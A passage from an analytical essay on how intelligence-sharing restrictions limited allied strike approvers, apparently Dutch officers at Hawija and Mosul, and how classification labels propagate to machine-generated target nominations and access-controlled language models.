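The red card holders should have received the remark anyway. It revealed nothing about the four informants, since anyone with a satellite photograph could see the houses. It would have corrected one officer's belief about where people lived and given both officers a reason to ask what would happen if the warehouses exploded. They could also have learned about the neighbourhood without Five Eyes access. The International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency, had confirmed that displaced people were arriving in the town, and Iraqi industrial zones often contain homes. The commission thinks a well-prepared detachment would have known this from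 public sources.

### Would more access have prevented the deaths?

Giving a Dutch officer access to every file probably would not, by itself, have revealed the quantity of explosives at the target, because nobody had written it down. The commission's main conclusion is that the intelligence services failed to notice how large that quantity was. General Terry approved the target even though his own country's agencies had produced the intelligence. According to the commission, he knowingly took a risk because the car bombs could have killed many people elsewhere.

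The American method of estimating civilian harm also leaves out secondary explosions, because planners cannot predict them consistently, so the commander has to allow for them from experience. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had made an additional assessment of this risk before the strike, based on the estimated quantity of explosives. The commission found no sign of any such estimate and could not identify the experts. The two red card holders wondered whether the minister meant them, but said they had made no such assessment.

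This is also the best argument that a better-informed approver could have helped. A trained reader with the whole file might have noticed that it didn't give the quantity of explosives. They could then have asked for more surveillance or refused the strike until someone provided a figure. The commission concluded that with the right staff in Qatar, the Dutch could have assessed the American intelligence and the choice of weapons more carefully, but not that they would have refused the strike.

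Replying to parliament on behalf of the Dutch cabinet, the Minister van Defensie (2025) accepted that the Netherlands had taken more risk than necessary with its staffing. The minister called heavy dependence on the Five Eyes unavoidable for a country with little intelligence of its own in a broad coalition. That is true, but it does not explain why the Dutch sent nobody to Qatar who was qualified to question the intelligence they did receive.

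### Denmark's intelligence officer

Denmark is not one of the Five Eyes either, but from the start of the campaign it sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer to Qatar. A senior officer at the Royal Danish Defence College told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that when the Danes turned down a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer had judged the intelligence too poor.

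The Danes seem to have made better use of limited access because they had someone who could recognize good intelligence. An intelligence officer may not be allowed to know an informant's name but can still ask when the informant last visited the site, whether the three sources are independent and why nobody has filmed the street at night. Vague answers are a reason to refuse the strike.

The evidence for this comparison is thin. It comes from one interview more than five years after the events, and the commission does not say how many strikes the Danes refused or whether those refusals were right. A cautious officer would also have turned down some genuine targets, perhaps leaving a car bomb factory operating longer. Still, the comparison shows that the Five Eyes restrictions did not make it impossible for a country to check the quality of intelligence.

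The Dutch could have done the same, and their own military intelligence service had pressed for something like it. After the commission published its report, the defence ministry found video of Hawija that it had said was overwritten, so the commission reopened its inquiry and again asked for documents the ministry had refused to provide. It published what it learned in an addendum in January 2026 (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026).

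On 31 October 2014, a few weeks into the campaign, the head of the service told the chief of the armed forces that Dutch staff at the coalition's headquarters could not see the data or intelligence behind American targets. That month, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that he had to take the estimate of civilian harm for one strike on trust because he was not allowed to see the calculation. Approvers use this estimate to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so the officer was relying on the Americans for that part of the legal assessment too. The commission concluded that the Dutch had based their legal checks on trust.

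The service set out five options, from changing nothing to sending enough specialists to help the coalition nominate and validate targets. A stronger intelligence position would have needed dozens of extra full-time posts and a few million euros, and the right people would have taken nine months to a year to arrive. The cabinet had already told parliament the maximum number of troops it would send, and moving specialists from elsewhere would have weakened other missions. The chief of the armed forces must have replied, but the ministry did not give the commission his answer. The first Dutch military intelligence specialist joined the targeting work in Qatar in mid-2016.

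The Netherlands' coalition partners also depended on it for intelligence to some extent. In December 2014 a Dutch liaison officer reported that the Netherlands had not yet shared any intelligence with the coalition and that its partners were waiting for some. Countries usually share more with allies that have something to offer, so contributing might have improved the intelligence the Netherlands received, although the addendum contains no direct evidence of this.

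When Dutch F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018, the defence ministry replaced the lone red card holder with a National Approval Authority, an officer supported by a team. According to the Dutch defence minister, the team included a pilot, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer, much like the Danish one. In 2020 the ministry also told red card holders more explicitly to ask about the target and the risk to civilians. Neither change gave the Dutch access to more Five Eyes material, and the ministry has not published figures showing whether the team refused more strikes.

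The Minister van Defensie (2026) told parliament in February that the commission believed the addendum confirmed structural shortcomings in the Dutch intelligence position in Iraq. The commission wants an assessment of whether the military intelligence service has since reached the higher standard it proposed in 2014. The minister promised to take this into account in existing plans to strengthen the service, and repeated the cabinet's view that the attack on Hawija was lawful.

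### Mosul, 22 March 2016

Nine months after Hawija, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the university campus in Mosul while another coalition country bombed the building next to it. The coalition had identified both as headquarters of Islamic State, which held the campus and used parts of it for military purposes. Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), an internal investigation for the chief of the Dutch armed forces, concludes that the Dutch target was in all likelihood a block of flats. The bombs probably killed two men, four women and a child from two families. The investigators presume all seven were civilians. According to the Dutch journalists who uncovered the case, the families were there that day to move their belongings to another home.

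The coalition had treated the two buildings as a single complex, but the investigators now believe a wall separated them. If so, the coalition may have used good evidence about one building to justify striking the other.

The intelligence behind the strike dated from 1 February and was 50 days old when the bombs fell. Islamic State probably housed its members and their families in the building for short periods, so the occupants could easily have changed in that time. The target folder looked complete, and the Dutch officers asked no questions about it. The investigators found no breach of the procedures in force and nothing in the information available to the Dutch that should have made them suspect civilians were there. They recommend that future missions consider how much time may pass between the last intelligence update and an attack, and pay more attention to the risks of depending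 on partners' intelligence.

Lack of access is only part of the explanation. The Dutch depended on their partners' intelligence and could not check for themselves that the building was a headquarters. But a date rarely identifies a source, so an officer can ask how old a report is without endangering anyone. The Dutch now had a legal adviser in Qatar but still no military intelligence specialist working on targets. An officer like the Danish one might have asked for newer pictures, though the investigators do not make that comparison.

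Information also moved slowly after the strike. Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to U.S. Central Command in 2017, but the command judged the report "non credible" and, as usual with reports it rejected, did not tell the Dutch. The Dutch ministry began its own investigation only when the newspaper NRC and two broadcasters published their findings in March 2023.

Defensiestaf then asked Central Command to reconsider the case and to send everything relevant that it held. Central Command replied officially in September 2025, sending classified documents and keeping to its original finding. The Dutch investigators were still waiting for answers to their follow-up questions when they completed their report in January 2026. The two allies disagree about whether a strike they planned and carried out together killed civilians, and the public cannot see the classified documents that might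 explain why. The Dutch account is better supported because the investigators visited the site and interviewed witnesses and relatives in Iraq, but they were working many years after the strike.

The investigators recommend that the Netherlands ask future coalition partners to report every allegation of civilian harm from a Dutch strike directly. If Central Command had done so in 2017, the Dutch could have interviewed witnesses six years earlier and might have learned sooner that a folder that looked complete could be wrong.

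### Ukraine: locations without sources

The United States went further in separating targets from the evidence for them when it supported Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, had given Ukrainian forces the locations of Russian targets without revealing how they had found them. The Ukrainians then decided whether to fire.

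A Ukrainian commander in this position has even less information for judging a target than the Dutch red card holders had. The Dutch saw photographs and heard the case for a target in meetings, while the Ukrainian commander receives only a location, which gives no grounds for accepting or rejecting the target. But unlike the Dutch over Iraq, the Ukrainians could check a location themselves where they had drones or troops within reach, and after the strike they could often see whether the Americans had been right. A commander who has checked fifty such locations has some basis for trusting the next one, at least if it is the same kind of target. That basis is weaker for a target deep inside Russia, far from any Ukrainian observer.

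The supplier can also stop sharing intelligence, as the United States did with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 during a dispute over peace talks. An army that depends on an ally for target locations will find it harder to press that ally for its sources.

### Allies that held back intelligence from the boat strikes

Originator control can also limit what the United States receives. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American attacks on them illegal and did not want to be complicit. Britain had previously helped the Americans find boats so that the coast guard could stop them and arrest the crews. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered his security services to suspend intelligence sharing with the United States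 over the strikes, although his ministers soon said cooperation against trafficking would continue.

If the report about Britain is right, the dispute was over how the intelligence was used and had little to do with protecting sources. The Dutch red card holders in Qatar knew that there was a Five Eyes room they could not enter, but an American officer deciding whether to strike a boat might have no sign that a British report was missing, even one that identified the crew as fishermen. No public evidence shows that this has happened. Britain could try to prevent it by sharing only reports that might stop an attack, but the Americans could then treat its silence about a boat as a reason to fire.

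## What approvers receive in place of withheld evidence

An approver who is not allowed to read an intelligence report usually receives a rewritten version. The writers remove whatever could identify the source, keep the main claim and often add a rating of how reliable it is.

Take the informant's report on the "assessed headquarters", and suppose that the allied service's original reads:

> On 4 March an electrician who services the generator at a three-storey house on Mill Street told us that the group's district commander meets his deputies on the top floor every Thursday. The electrician has never been further than the yard. He heard about the meetings in January from his cousin, a guard at the house. On his last visit, on 2 March, he saw no guards, and there were children's clothes on the washing line.

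The service will not release this to the officer, but agrees to write a version for a wider readership.

### Rewriting the report

The electrician's identity is removed first, because if the report leaked, the group could find him within minutes, and his cousin would be in danger too. The version the officer receives calls him "a source with access to the site" and leaves out the generator, the yard and the cousin. The officer can no longer ask whether the source has ever been upstairs, or whether he saw the meetings or only heard about them.

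Next the service makes the time and place vaguer, because few people visited the house on 2 March. "On 4 March" becomes "in March", "every Thursday" becomes "regularly", and the address becomes "the north of the town". An analyst who has read the original must match this description to a building. The officer cannot check the match or learn that a strike on a Tuesday would probably miss the commander.

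The service then keeps the conclusion and cuts the remaining details, including the missing guards and the children's clothes. It does this partly because readers mainly want to know where the commander is, and partly because only someone in the yard would have noticed the clothes. Without these details, the officer reading the report has no reason to ask whether a family has moved in.

One sentence is left: "In March a source with access to a site in the north of the town reported that the district commander regularly meets his deputies there." The service adds the grade B2, meaning the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. The officer has the service's opinion of the report but cannot ask how it reached that opinion, because the report no longer includes the facts that would explain it.

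The intelligence service had a reason for everything it removed from the report. Details that would help an officer judge it, such as where the source was standing, would often also identify the source.

### Tear lines

American agencies often put the rewritten version of a report below a tear line. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still shows the 2012 version.

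Facts and judgements below the line must be consistent with the original, but writers may leave out anything that identifies the source, all sensitive compartmented information, and intelligence from a foreign government that has restricted its use. Because the text need not be complete, the sentence about the commander's meetings would pass, since nothing in it conflicts with what the electrician said.

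An originator-controlled report must come with a tear line if it contains threat information. The directive does not define "threat information", so a report on where a commander holds meetings might not qualify. Finished assessments that combine several kinds of intelligence are exempt. An approver's intelligence staff can still request a tear line for an exempt report, or a fuller one for a report that already has one, and can suggest the wording. If the agency refuses, it must give a reason, and the staff can appeal to the agency's head.

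The agency should answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. But "urgent" means an imminent threat to Americans or the United States, so a request about a strike to protect an ally's civilians could take the full week.

Agencies must also tell recipients promptly if they change their assessment of a source's credibility. If the electrician turned out to be inventing stories, everyone who received the tear line should hear about it. But an officer who had read only a target folder that quoted the tear line would find out only if somebody remembered to correct the folder.

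ODNI's directive is stricter about unevaluated reports of threats inside the United States. Tear lines for these reports must state whether the source is "potentially credible" or of "undetermined" credibility, with as much context as secrecy allows. The directive does not require this for reports on targets abroad, so a US police chief has a stronger claim to a statement about the source's credibility than an officer deciding whether to approve a strike overseas.

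### Describing a source without naming it

ODNI's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* covers the assessments that analysts write from such reports. Each source gets a numbered endnote with its originator, date and an identifier that a cleared reader can use to find it. Analysts should also describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access, motives, possible bias and the chance that the enemy planted the information. If the information is much older than the report, they should say so. A reader of the full assessment would therefore learn that the claim about the meetings dated from January.

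ODNI strongly encourages analysts to add a statement about the sources as a whole, but does not require one. The statement should cover the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most, and which corroborate or contradict each other.

An analyst who met all these requirements would restore most of what the allied service cut, but the requirements loosen as the readership widens. In a downgraded copy, analysts change the sourcing or, if necessary, remove it. In a product with a tear line, the endnotes go above the line with the restricted text. Sometimes only the identifier remains, because it is unclassified.

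In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may also issue an assessment without its sourcing. It then has up to 30 days to add it, by which time the strike may be over. The directive applies only to types of assessment on a central list, and it does not mention target folders.

Officials have recognized part of the problem in ODNI's *ICD 208*, which calls for guidance on how to describe sources at different classification levels so that agencies can release their analysis more widely.

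### "Likely" and "moderate confidence"

American analysts also use standard terms for uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. The director of national intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. If the analysts' estimates are accurate, an officer who approves strikes on ten "likely" headquarters should expect at least two, and possibly four, to be something else.

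Confidence is separate from likelihood and refers to the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst might write, "The commander very likely uses the house as a headquarters. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." Analysts must put the two in separate sentences because readers confuse them. ODNI gives percentages for the likelihood terms but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, and agencies have applied different criteria. A reader without access to the evidence cannot tell whether "moderate" reflects one excellent source or five poor ones.

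In spring 2011, analysts and officials debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, put the probability at anywhere from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that President Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading, and they argue that such a range can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure. An officer who cannot see the evidence might still want to know the range, because it shows that people who have seen the evidence disagree.

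It is also hard for one person, such as an officer reading alone, to tell whether a report meets the standards. In *Better Together*, 15 raters used criteria from the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual scores were unreliable despite training, but group averages had good to excellent reliability. The paper recommends at least three raters for each report and says real problems will probably be harder.

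### Grades from A1 to F6

The grade on the electrician's report uses a scale that British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The letter rates the source and the number rates the information.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
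| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The targeting database's default entry has the same wording as the sixth level of credibility.

Officers are supposed to judge the letter and the number separately. The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the number on how well the new claim fits what else the officers know. An improbable rumour from a trusted informant is therefore rated A5, while a habitual liar's report is rated E1 if other sources confirm it.

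In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course understood the scale. The captains chose the report more likely to be true from each of 100 pairs of graded reports, assigned probabilities to the grades, and repeated the tasks two weeks later. About three-quarters treated the letter and the number as closely linked. Each captain's probabilities were fairly stable, but they varied widely from one captain to another, so an officer who reads "probably true" may have a very different probability in mind from the analyst who wrote it. Samet excluded another 12 captains because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results may understate the confusion.

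People who assign the grades also have trouble with them. Samet describes an Army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the grades were matching pairs, such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. The pattern suggests that officers chose one half of the grade and matched the other to it, although reliable sources may well send more credible reports. If three-quarters of all reports are graded B2, the grade does little to distinguish good reports from bad.

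In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course graded reports that the school had also graded. Their letter grades differed from the school's about 15 per cent of the time, and their number grades about 49 per cent of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve the results.

In a much more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts judged grades with no reports attached. They rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5, but A5 as more trustworthy. A group of 175 members of the public, few of whom knew the scale, also found A5 more trustworthy.

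None of these experiments tested officers who approve strikes, and the Army experiments are about 50 years old. Still, commanders probably get less practice with the scale than analysts do, so there is little reason to expect them to read it more consistently. Samet suggested replacing the two characters with a single probability that the report is true. That would remove the ambiguity of "probably", but an officer could no longer tell doubts about the source from doubts about the claim.

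### Accurate sentences that mislead

Suppose an analyst now combines the electrician's report with the intercepted calls, in which a man tells a friend that the commander meets his deputies at the house. The target folder reads:

> In March a source with access to the site reported that the district commander regularly meets his deputies there. Intercepted calls support this. No other report contradicts it.

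Each sentence is accurate, but an officer would probably conclude, wrongly, that someone saw the commander at the house in March, that a second person confirmed it and that no evidence points the other way.

The man on the phone is the electrician's cousin, so both reports come from one guard. The agency that intercepted the calls does not know who the electrician is, and the service that runs the electrician does not know whose calls the agency recorded. The service might even raise its report's grade from B2 to B1, "confirmed by other sources", because of the calls. An officer who counts one guard as two sources will think the claim is more likely than it is. Someone would need access to both full reports to discover the mistake.

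The date is misleading as well. The electrician spoke to the service in March, but he had heard about the meetings from the guard in January. If the strike takes place in late April, the information is about three months old, compared with 50 days at Mosul. A report can also seem fresher each time someone repeats it. The service's version is from March, the analyst's assessment may be from early April and the target folder from the week before the strike.

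The statement "No other report contradicts it" is true only because the contrary evidence was in the same report. The electrician saw no guards and noticed children's clothes, which suggests that the group had left and a family had moved in. ODNI requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, but this analyst may have received only the rewritten version. The analyst could also have written the same sentence in good faith if a report in a compartment they were not cleared for had placed the commander in a different town since February. The sentence would then have meant only that no report the analyst could read contradicted the claim.

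The phrase "access to the site" doesn't show how indirectly the source knew. The source, an electrician, had access to the yard, but the meetings were supposedly on the top floor. His claim came from a guard, who might have been boasting or repeating gossip. The B in the electrician's grade reflects his own record, and nobody had graded the guard.

Secrecy did not require all of these omissions. The folder could have marked the information as secondhand and dating from January without revealing much about the electrician. Revealing that the calls and the report shared a source would have been riskier, because the group could then have looked for a guard who talked to both people. There are no public figures on how often real summaries mislead in these ways, and this one fails in all four because the example was designed to.

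### Databases that show a different value

Some secure databases store several versions of the same record and show each reader the one that matches their clearance, a technique called polyinstantiation. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, this conceals from an officer that anything is missing.

Computer scientists developed polyinstantiation in the late 1980s for databases shared by people with different clearances. Suppose such a database lists the use of each building, and the true entry for one warehouse, "listening post", is Top Secret. If readers with a Secret clearance see the word "restricted", they learn that something about the warehouse is secret and may guess what it is. If they see a blank, one of them may try to fill it in with "storage". The database could reject the new entry, which would reveal that something was already there, or overwrite the old one, which would destroy the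 secret information. Polyinstantiation avoids both problems by keeping both entries and showing "storage" to readers with a Secret clearance and "listening post" to those cleared to see it.

The lower entry can start as an honest mistake, or it can be a cover story that someone who knows the truth writes to stop others from asking about it.

The word "storage" would not prompt an officer to make enquiries before approving a strike, as a blank might. Two officers could look up the same building, get different answers and disagree about whether to attack it, and the better-informed one might not be free to explain why. If the listening post belonged to their own side, the agency running it could object during vetting, but in a crisis the post's protection would depend on the standing list of sensitive entities. A cover story could also put civilians at risk, for example if it described a house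 as empty because an agency was hiding an informant's family there.

Some database designers object to storing entries they know to be false. They would rather show "restricted", even though this tells readers that a secret exists. There is no public evidence that American targeting databases use polyinstantiation, or that it has contributed to a mistaken strike. If one did use it, checking the building in a second system might not help, because that system could have copied the false entry.

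## How machine-generated nominations inherit access restrictions

An analyst who combines an informant's report with intercepted calls can choose how much of each to put in the target folder. When a program combines them, the result may be only a set of coordinates and a score, with no text that anyone could cut to protect a source. Security rules therefore give the result every restriction that applied to its inputs, so fewer people are likely to have permission to read a nomination that draws on more intelligence.

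### The label rule

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, researchers at the MITRE Corporation in the United States, proposed rules for computers that hold information at several classification levels. A program can read a file only if the person running it is cleared to read it. A program running at Top Secret cannot write to a Secret file, because it might copy Top Secret material into it. Under these rules, a program that has read the intercepted calls cannot send even a map reference to a Secret network until someone with the authority to downgrade the material does so.

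In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) worked out that a program's output should take the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as the label of each of its inputs. This label is the "join" of the input labels. The model arranges labels in a lattice, which means that any two labels have a join.

An intelligence report's label has three main parts: a classification level L, a set of compartments C and a list R of the countries that may see the report. When a program combines n reports, its result takes:

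- the highest level: L = max(L₁, …, Lₙ)
- every compartment: C = C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ
- only the countries on every list: R = R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

An officer with a need to know may read a machine-generated nomination if their clearance meets its classification level, they have been admitted to all its compartments, and their country is on its release list. The nomination inherits the restrictions of every report used to produce it, so adding a report never gives a new reader access. If any of those reports are originator-controlled, each agency that supplied one must also agree before anyone forwards the nomination.

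American staff apply nearly the same rule by hand when they mark a document. According to the marking manual that ODNI (2021) released under freedom of information law, the line at the top of the page shows the highest classification level of any paragraph, every compartment, and only the countries that appear on all the release lists. The document can also be marked more strictly than any of its paragraphs if facts that are harmless separately reveal a secret together.

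In Denning's model, an input's restrictions apply in full to the result, however little the input contributed. An intercept that raised a score from 90 to 91 per cent restricts the result as much as one that decided it. The reason, according to Sandhu (1993) in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, is that security staff who do not know what a program does with a file have to assume that anything it read could be in what it wrote. This assumption is reasonable for software whose workings nobody can follow, but it means that a trivial input can prevent anyone not cleared for it from seeing a nomination.

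Denning also showed that a program can reveal information from a report without copying any of it. Suppose a program lists every guarded house in the town but drops any house where the intercepted calls suggest that an informant lives. An officer who notices that one guarded house is missing has learned something about the calls. The whole list therefore needs the same label as the calls, even though every address on it could have come from a street map.

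### Four reports and a Dutch approver

Suppose the officer deciding on the Mill Street strike is Dutch and the intercepted calls belong to the United States. The officer has a Top Secret clearance, and the Americans have admitted them to compartment A, which covers satellite images, but not to compartment B, which covers the calls. A program uses four reports on the house.

| Report | Level | Compartments | Countries that may see it |
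| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone video | Secret | none | US, Britain, Netherlands, Denmark |
| Satellite image | Top Secret | A | US, Britain, Netherlands |
| Electrician's report, rewritten | Secret | none | US, Netherlands, Denmark |
| Intercepted calls | Top Secret | B | US only (NOFORN) |
| Nomination from all four | Top Secret | A and B | US only (NOFORN) |

The Dutch officer may read three of the four reports but not the nomination. Without the calls, the nomination would be labeled Top Secret, compartment A, releasable to the United States and the Netherlands, and the officer could read it. With the calls included, the officer could not read it even if the Dutch had filmed the drone video, so a country can supply part of the evidence and still be unable to see the result.

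A nomination can become NOFORN without any NOFORN input. If one report is releasable to the Americans and the Dutch, and another to the Americans and the British, the United States is the only country on both lists, so ODNI's manual requires the combined document to be marked NOFORN. It requires the same when some paragraphs have a release list and others have no release marking. A few unmarked rows from an old database could therefore prevent a program's output from being shared with any ally.

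A foreign disclosure officer can release a target folder without its NOFORN paragraph, but a score has no paragraphs to remove.

### More inputs, fewer readers

Suppose an approver can read a nomination only if allowed to see all its inputs. If the approver has a 90 per cent chance of being allowed to see any given input, and the restrictions on the inputs are independent of each other, the chance of being allowed to read a nomination with n inputs is 0.9ⁿ. This is 59 per cent for 5 inputs, 12 per cent for 20 and about 0.5 per cent for 50. With 50 inputs, the approver would be allowed to see 45 of them on average, but would almost never be allowed to read the nomination.

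When a nomination draws on many inputs, an approver can have good access to each and still be unlikely to see them all. If the approver has a 99 per cent chance of being allowed to see each of 300 inputs, independently of the others, the chance of seeing all of them is only about 5 per cent. For an even chance, the figure for each input would have to be about 99.8 per cent.

Real access restrictions are correlated. If all 50 inputs come from one drone feed, a single access decision covers them all, and the chance of seeing everything stays at 90 per cent. If they come from five feeds of ten records each, with one decision per feed, the chance is 59 per cent, the same as for five independent inputs. Counting the owners and compartments behind a nomination is therefore more informative than counting its records.

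Restrictions can also overlap less than chance would suggest. If every nomination includes one report that some ally refuses to share, an approver may see nine inputs in ten but never a complete set. The table shows the range of possibilities when the approver's chance of being able to see each input stays at 90 per cent.

| Inputs | Restrictions never overlap | Independent | Restrictions always coincide |
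| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.5% | 90% |

An average can also hide differences between officers. If nine Americans can see everything and one Dutch officer can see nothing, the average is still 90 per cent. The Dutch red card holders in Qatar were closer to this case, because a few rules about the Five Eyes barred them from most of the material at once. The 90 per cent is only an illustration, since no government publishes the real figures.

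### Keeping the nomination at the highest level

The safest way to protect the sources is to leave the nomination where the program produced it, so that only people with access to all the inputs can read it. Those people can check it properly because they can see the restricted reports together. They might notice, for example, that the electrician's report and the intercepted calls both come from the same guard.

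There may be very few people with enough access. Sandhu notes that organizations handling the most sensitive information sometimes clear nobody for everything. Those who do have enough access may be intelligence staff with no authority to approve a strike, while the red card holder who has that authority can't see the information. A coalition can't solve this by moving the decision to a better-cleared American, because the Dutch government lent its aircraft on the condition that a Dutch officer could refuse.

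Cleared reviewers could check the nomination and send the approver a one-word recommendation. The approver would then rely on their judgement, much as with a vote to "concur" in vetting. A few reviewers facing hundreds of nominations might have little time for each.

### Passing down a location and a score

Someone with release authority can instead reduce the nomination to a location, a label and a score. Under the label rule, all three are still as secret as the calls, because the program used the calls to produce them. Sandhu describes such releases as exceptions to the lattice, in which a trusted process removes the sensitive parts before the information moves to a lower level. Armed forces have to make some exceptions, because a pilot needs to know the target's location.

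A score can hide how much each report contributed to it. Suppose the program starts with a 20 per cent chance that the house is a headquarters, or odds of 1 to 4, and treats the four reports as independent. The video, the satellite image and the electrician's report each double the odds, bringing them to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The calls multiply the odds by five, to 10 to 1, so the Dutch officer receives a score of 91 per cent.

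But the calls and the electrician's report come from the same guard, so the program has counted him twice. An officer who read "Intercepted calls support this" in the folder could at least ask about the calls. A score of 91 per cent does not show how many sources there were or whether anyone had looked at the house since March. Another house could get the same score from one excellent photograph.

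The approver may not receive a score. The defence publisher Janes reported after conversations with the software company Palantir in May 2026 that a soldier in trials had approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In another example from the company, its platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot may rely on checks that others made earlier, but cannot repeat them from the message alone. By contrast, the Ukrainians who received locations from Wiesbaden could sometimes send a drone to look.

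### Recomputing from releasable data only

The program could also run again using only reports that the Dutch officer may see. It would give a score of 67 per cent, and the officer could read every report used to produce it. The officer's clearance would also cover the label on the result.

However, the score would ignore relevant evidence. If the calls are genuine and independent of the electrician, the officer might refuse to strike a real headquarters. Leaving out a closed report is more dangerous when it gives a reason not to strike. Suppose that instead of the calls, the Americans have a NOFORN report that a family rented the house in February, which divides the odds by ten. The score from all the reports would be 17 per cent, but the Dutch officer would still see 67 per cent.

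The choice of houses can also reveal restricted information. If the program selects houses using all the data but recomputes their scores from releasable data alone, an officer who sees a low score can infer that restricted reports point to that house. To prevent this, the program would have to select houses using only releasable data, and it would then miss any that only the restricted reports could identify.

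A program limited to releasable data may also perform worse overall. *DOMBA (2024)*, a paper on language models for organizations, found that training a separate model for each access level could make the models substantially less useful because each had too little data. Language models for office work are very different from targeting software, but any program that learns from examples could have this problem. A score based only on releasable data is more useful as a check alongside the full score than as a replacement for it, although the gap between the two would reveal something about the closed reports.

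### When the explanation is secret too

The Dutch officer might ask why the score is 91 per cent. A good answer would be, "Without the intercepted calls of 14 March, it would be 67 per cent." But that answer reveals that someone was listening to a phone on that date. An explanation that includes the decisive input is as secret as the input, and under Denning's rule it takes the same label as the nomination.

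Vaguer explanations are safer but less useful. The officer can still learn the kind of source from "communications intelligence", but almost nothing from "multiple sources". If someone deletes the most important reason and leaves the rest, the officer may think the video and the electrician's report alone justified 91 per cent.

Letting the officer experiment with the program could also reveal the source. The officer might ask it to leave out the video, the satellite image and the electrician's report. If there were no other evidence, the score would fall to 20 per cent. It falls only to 56 per cent because the calls are still in the calculation. The officer can then work out that hidden evidence multiplied the odds by five. Security staff would therefore have reason to block questions that a careful approver would ask.

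One possible compromise is to adjust the amount of detail to the reader. *Contextual Candour (2026)* describes training language models to do this, with penalties for revealing too much and for giving everyone the same answer. One officer might read "intercepted calls on 14 March" and another "recent reporting on communications", like an automatic tear line. In tests on business and medical material, the method leaked much less than the alternatives while keeping the answers useful. The data were synthetic or adapted, and other language models judged most of the results. The method does not rule out leaks, so it might not satisfy a service whose informant could die because of one mistake.

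In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks describes the wider problem as one black box inside another: secrecy hides national security decisions from outsiders, and even the people using AI to make those decisions often cannot tell how it reached a recommendation. Deeks is mainly concerned with whether Congress, courts and government lawyers can check the executive, but adds that the people making the decisions cannot fully understand them either.

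An approver can gain a better understanding of a model without gaining access to the intelligence it uses, and vice versa. Research that makes models easier to understand would help an American who can read every call much more than the Dutch officer, who cannot.

### Models trained on restricted data

A program's results may also depend on secret data it was trained on before anyone mentioned Mill Street. Suppose engineers train a model on NOFORN drone footage to recognize headquarters, and the Dutch officer uses it on a new Dutch video. The result still depends on the drone footage, because the model learned from it how to recognize headquarters. Strictly applied, the label rule makes the result NOFORN, even though the only video the officer used belongs to the Dutch.

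In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose an equally strict rule for companies. Under their rule, a person could use a fine-tuned model (one given extra training on particular documents) only if they may read every sensitive document in that training. Models can repeat or paraphrase their training documents, sometimes in answer to an innocent question. Output filters catch some leaks, but they cannot determine whether an answer came from a document the user may not see.

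If a company trains one model on all its documents, there may be no one who is allowed to use it. A model trained only on documents open to everyone misses much of what the company knows. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for a group of users and a set of documents such that every user in the group may read every document in the set. Finding the best such pair is computationally hard, so they start from existing access lists and expand them where possible. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

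The same rule can apply to documents that a program looks up when someone asks a question. If an American and a Dutch officer question it together, the program should use only material both are allowed to see. This protects the sources but could make a joint discussion of the target less informed than one between Americans.

A model that only draws boxes around vehicles can leak its training data in fewer ways than one that writes paragraphs, so governments may reasonably decide to release some vehicle-detection models to allies. No public document shows how the United States labels the output of a targeting model trained on restricted footage.

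Other researchers want a single model to serve people with different permissions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations (2025)* describes AdapterSwap, which keeps material from each access level in a separate add-on and loads only the add-ons the user is allowed to access. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks (2026)* proposes models with a public mode and a mode that needs a key. In its tests, the keyed mode learned a new language and some invented facts from private data without passing them to the public mode. *DOMBA* trains two models on documents from different access levels and combines their answers to limit what either can reveal alone.

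All of these are ways to stop secrets from leaking, so they do not give an approver the missing evidence. If such a system worked perfectly, a Dutch officer without the key would get the releasable-only answer, with its 67 per cent.

### Maven and American data policy

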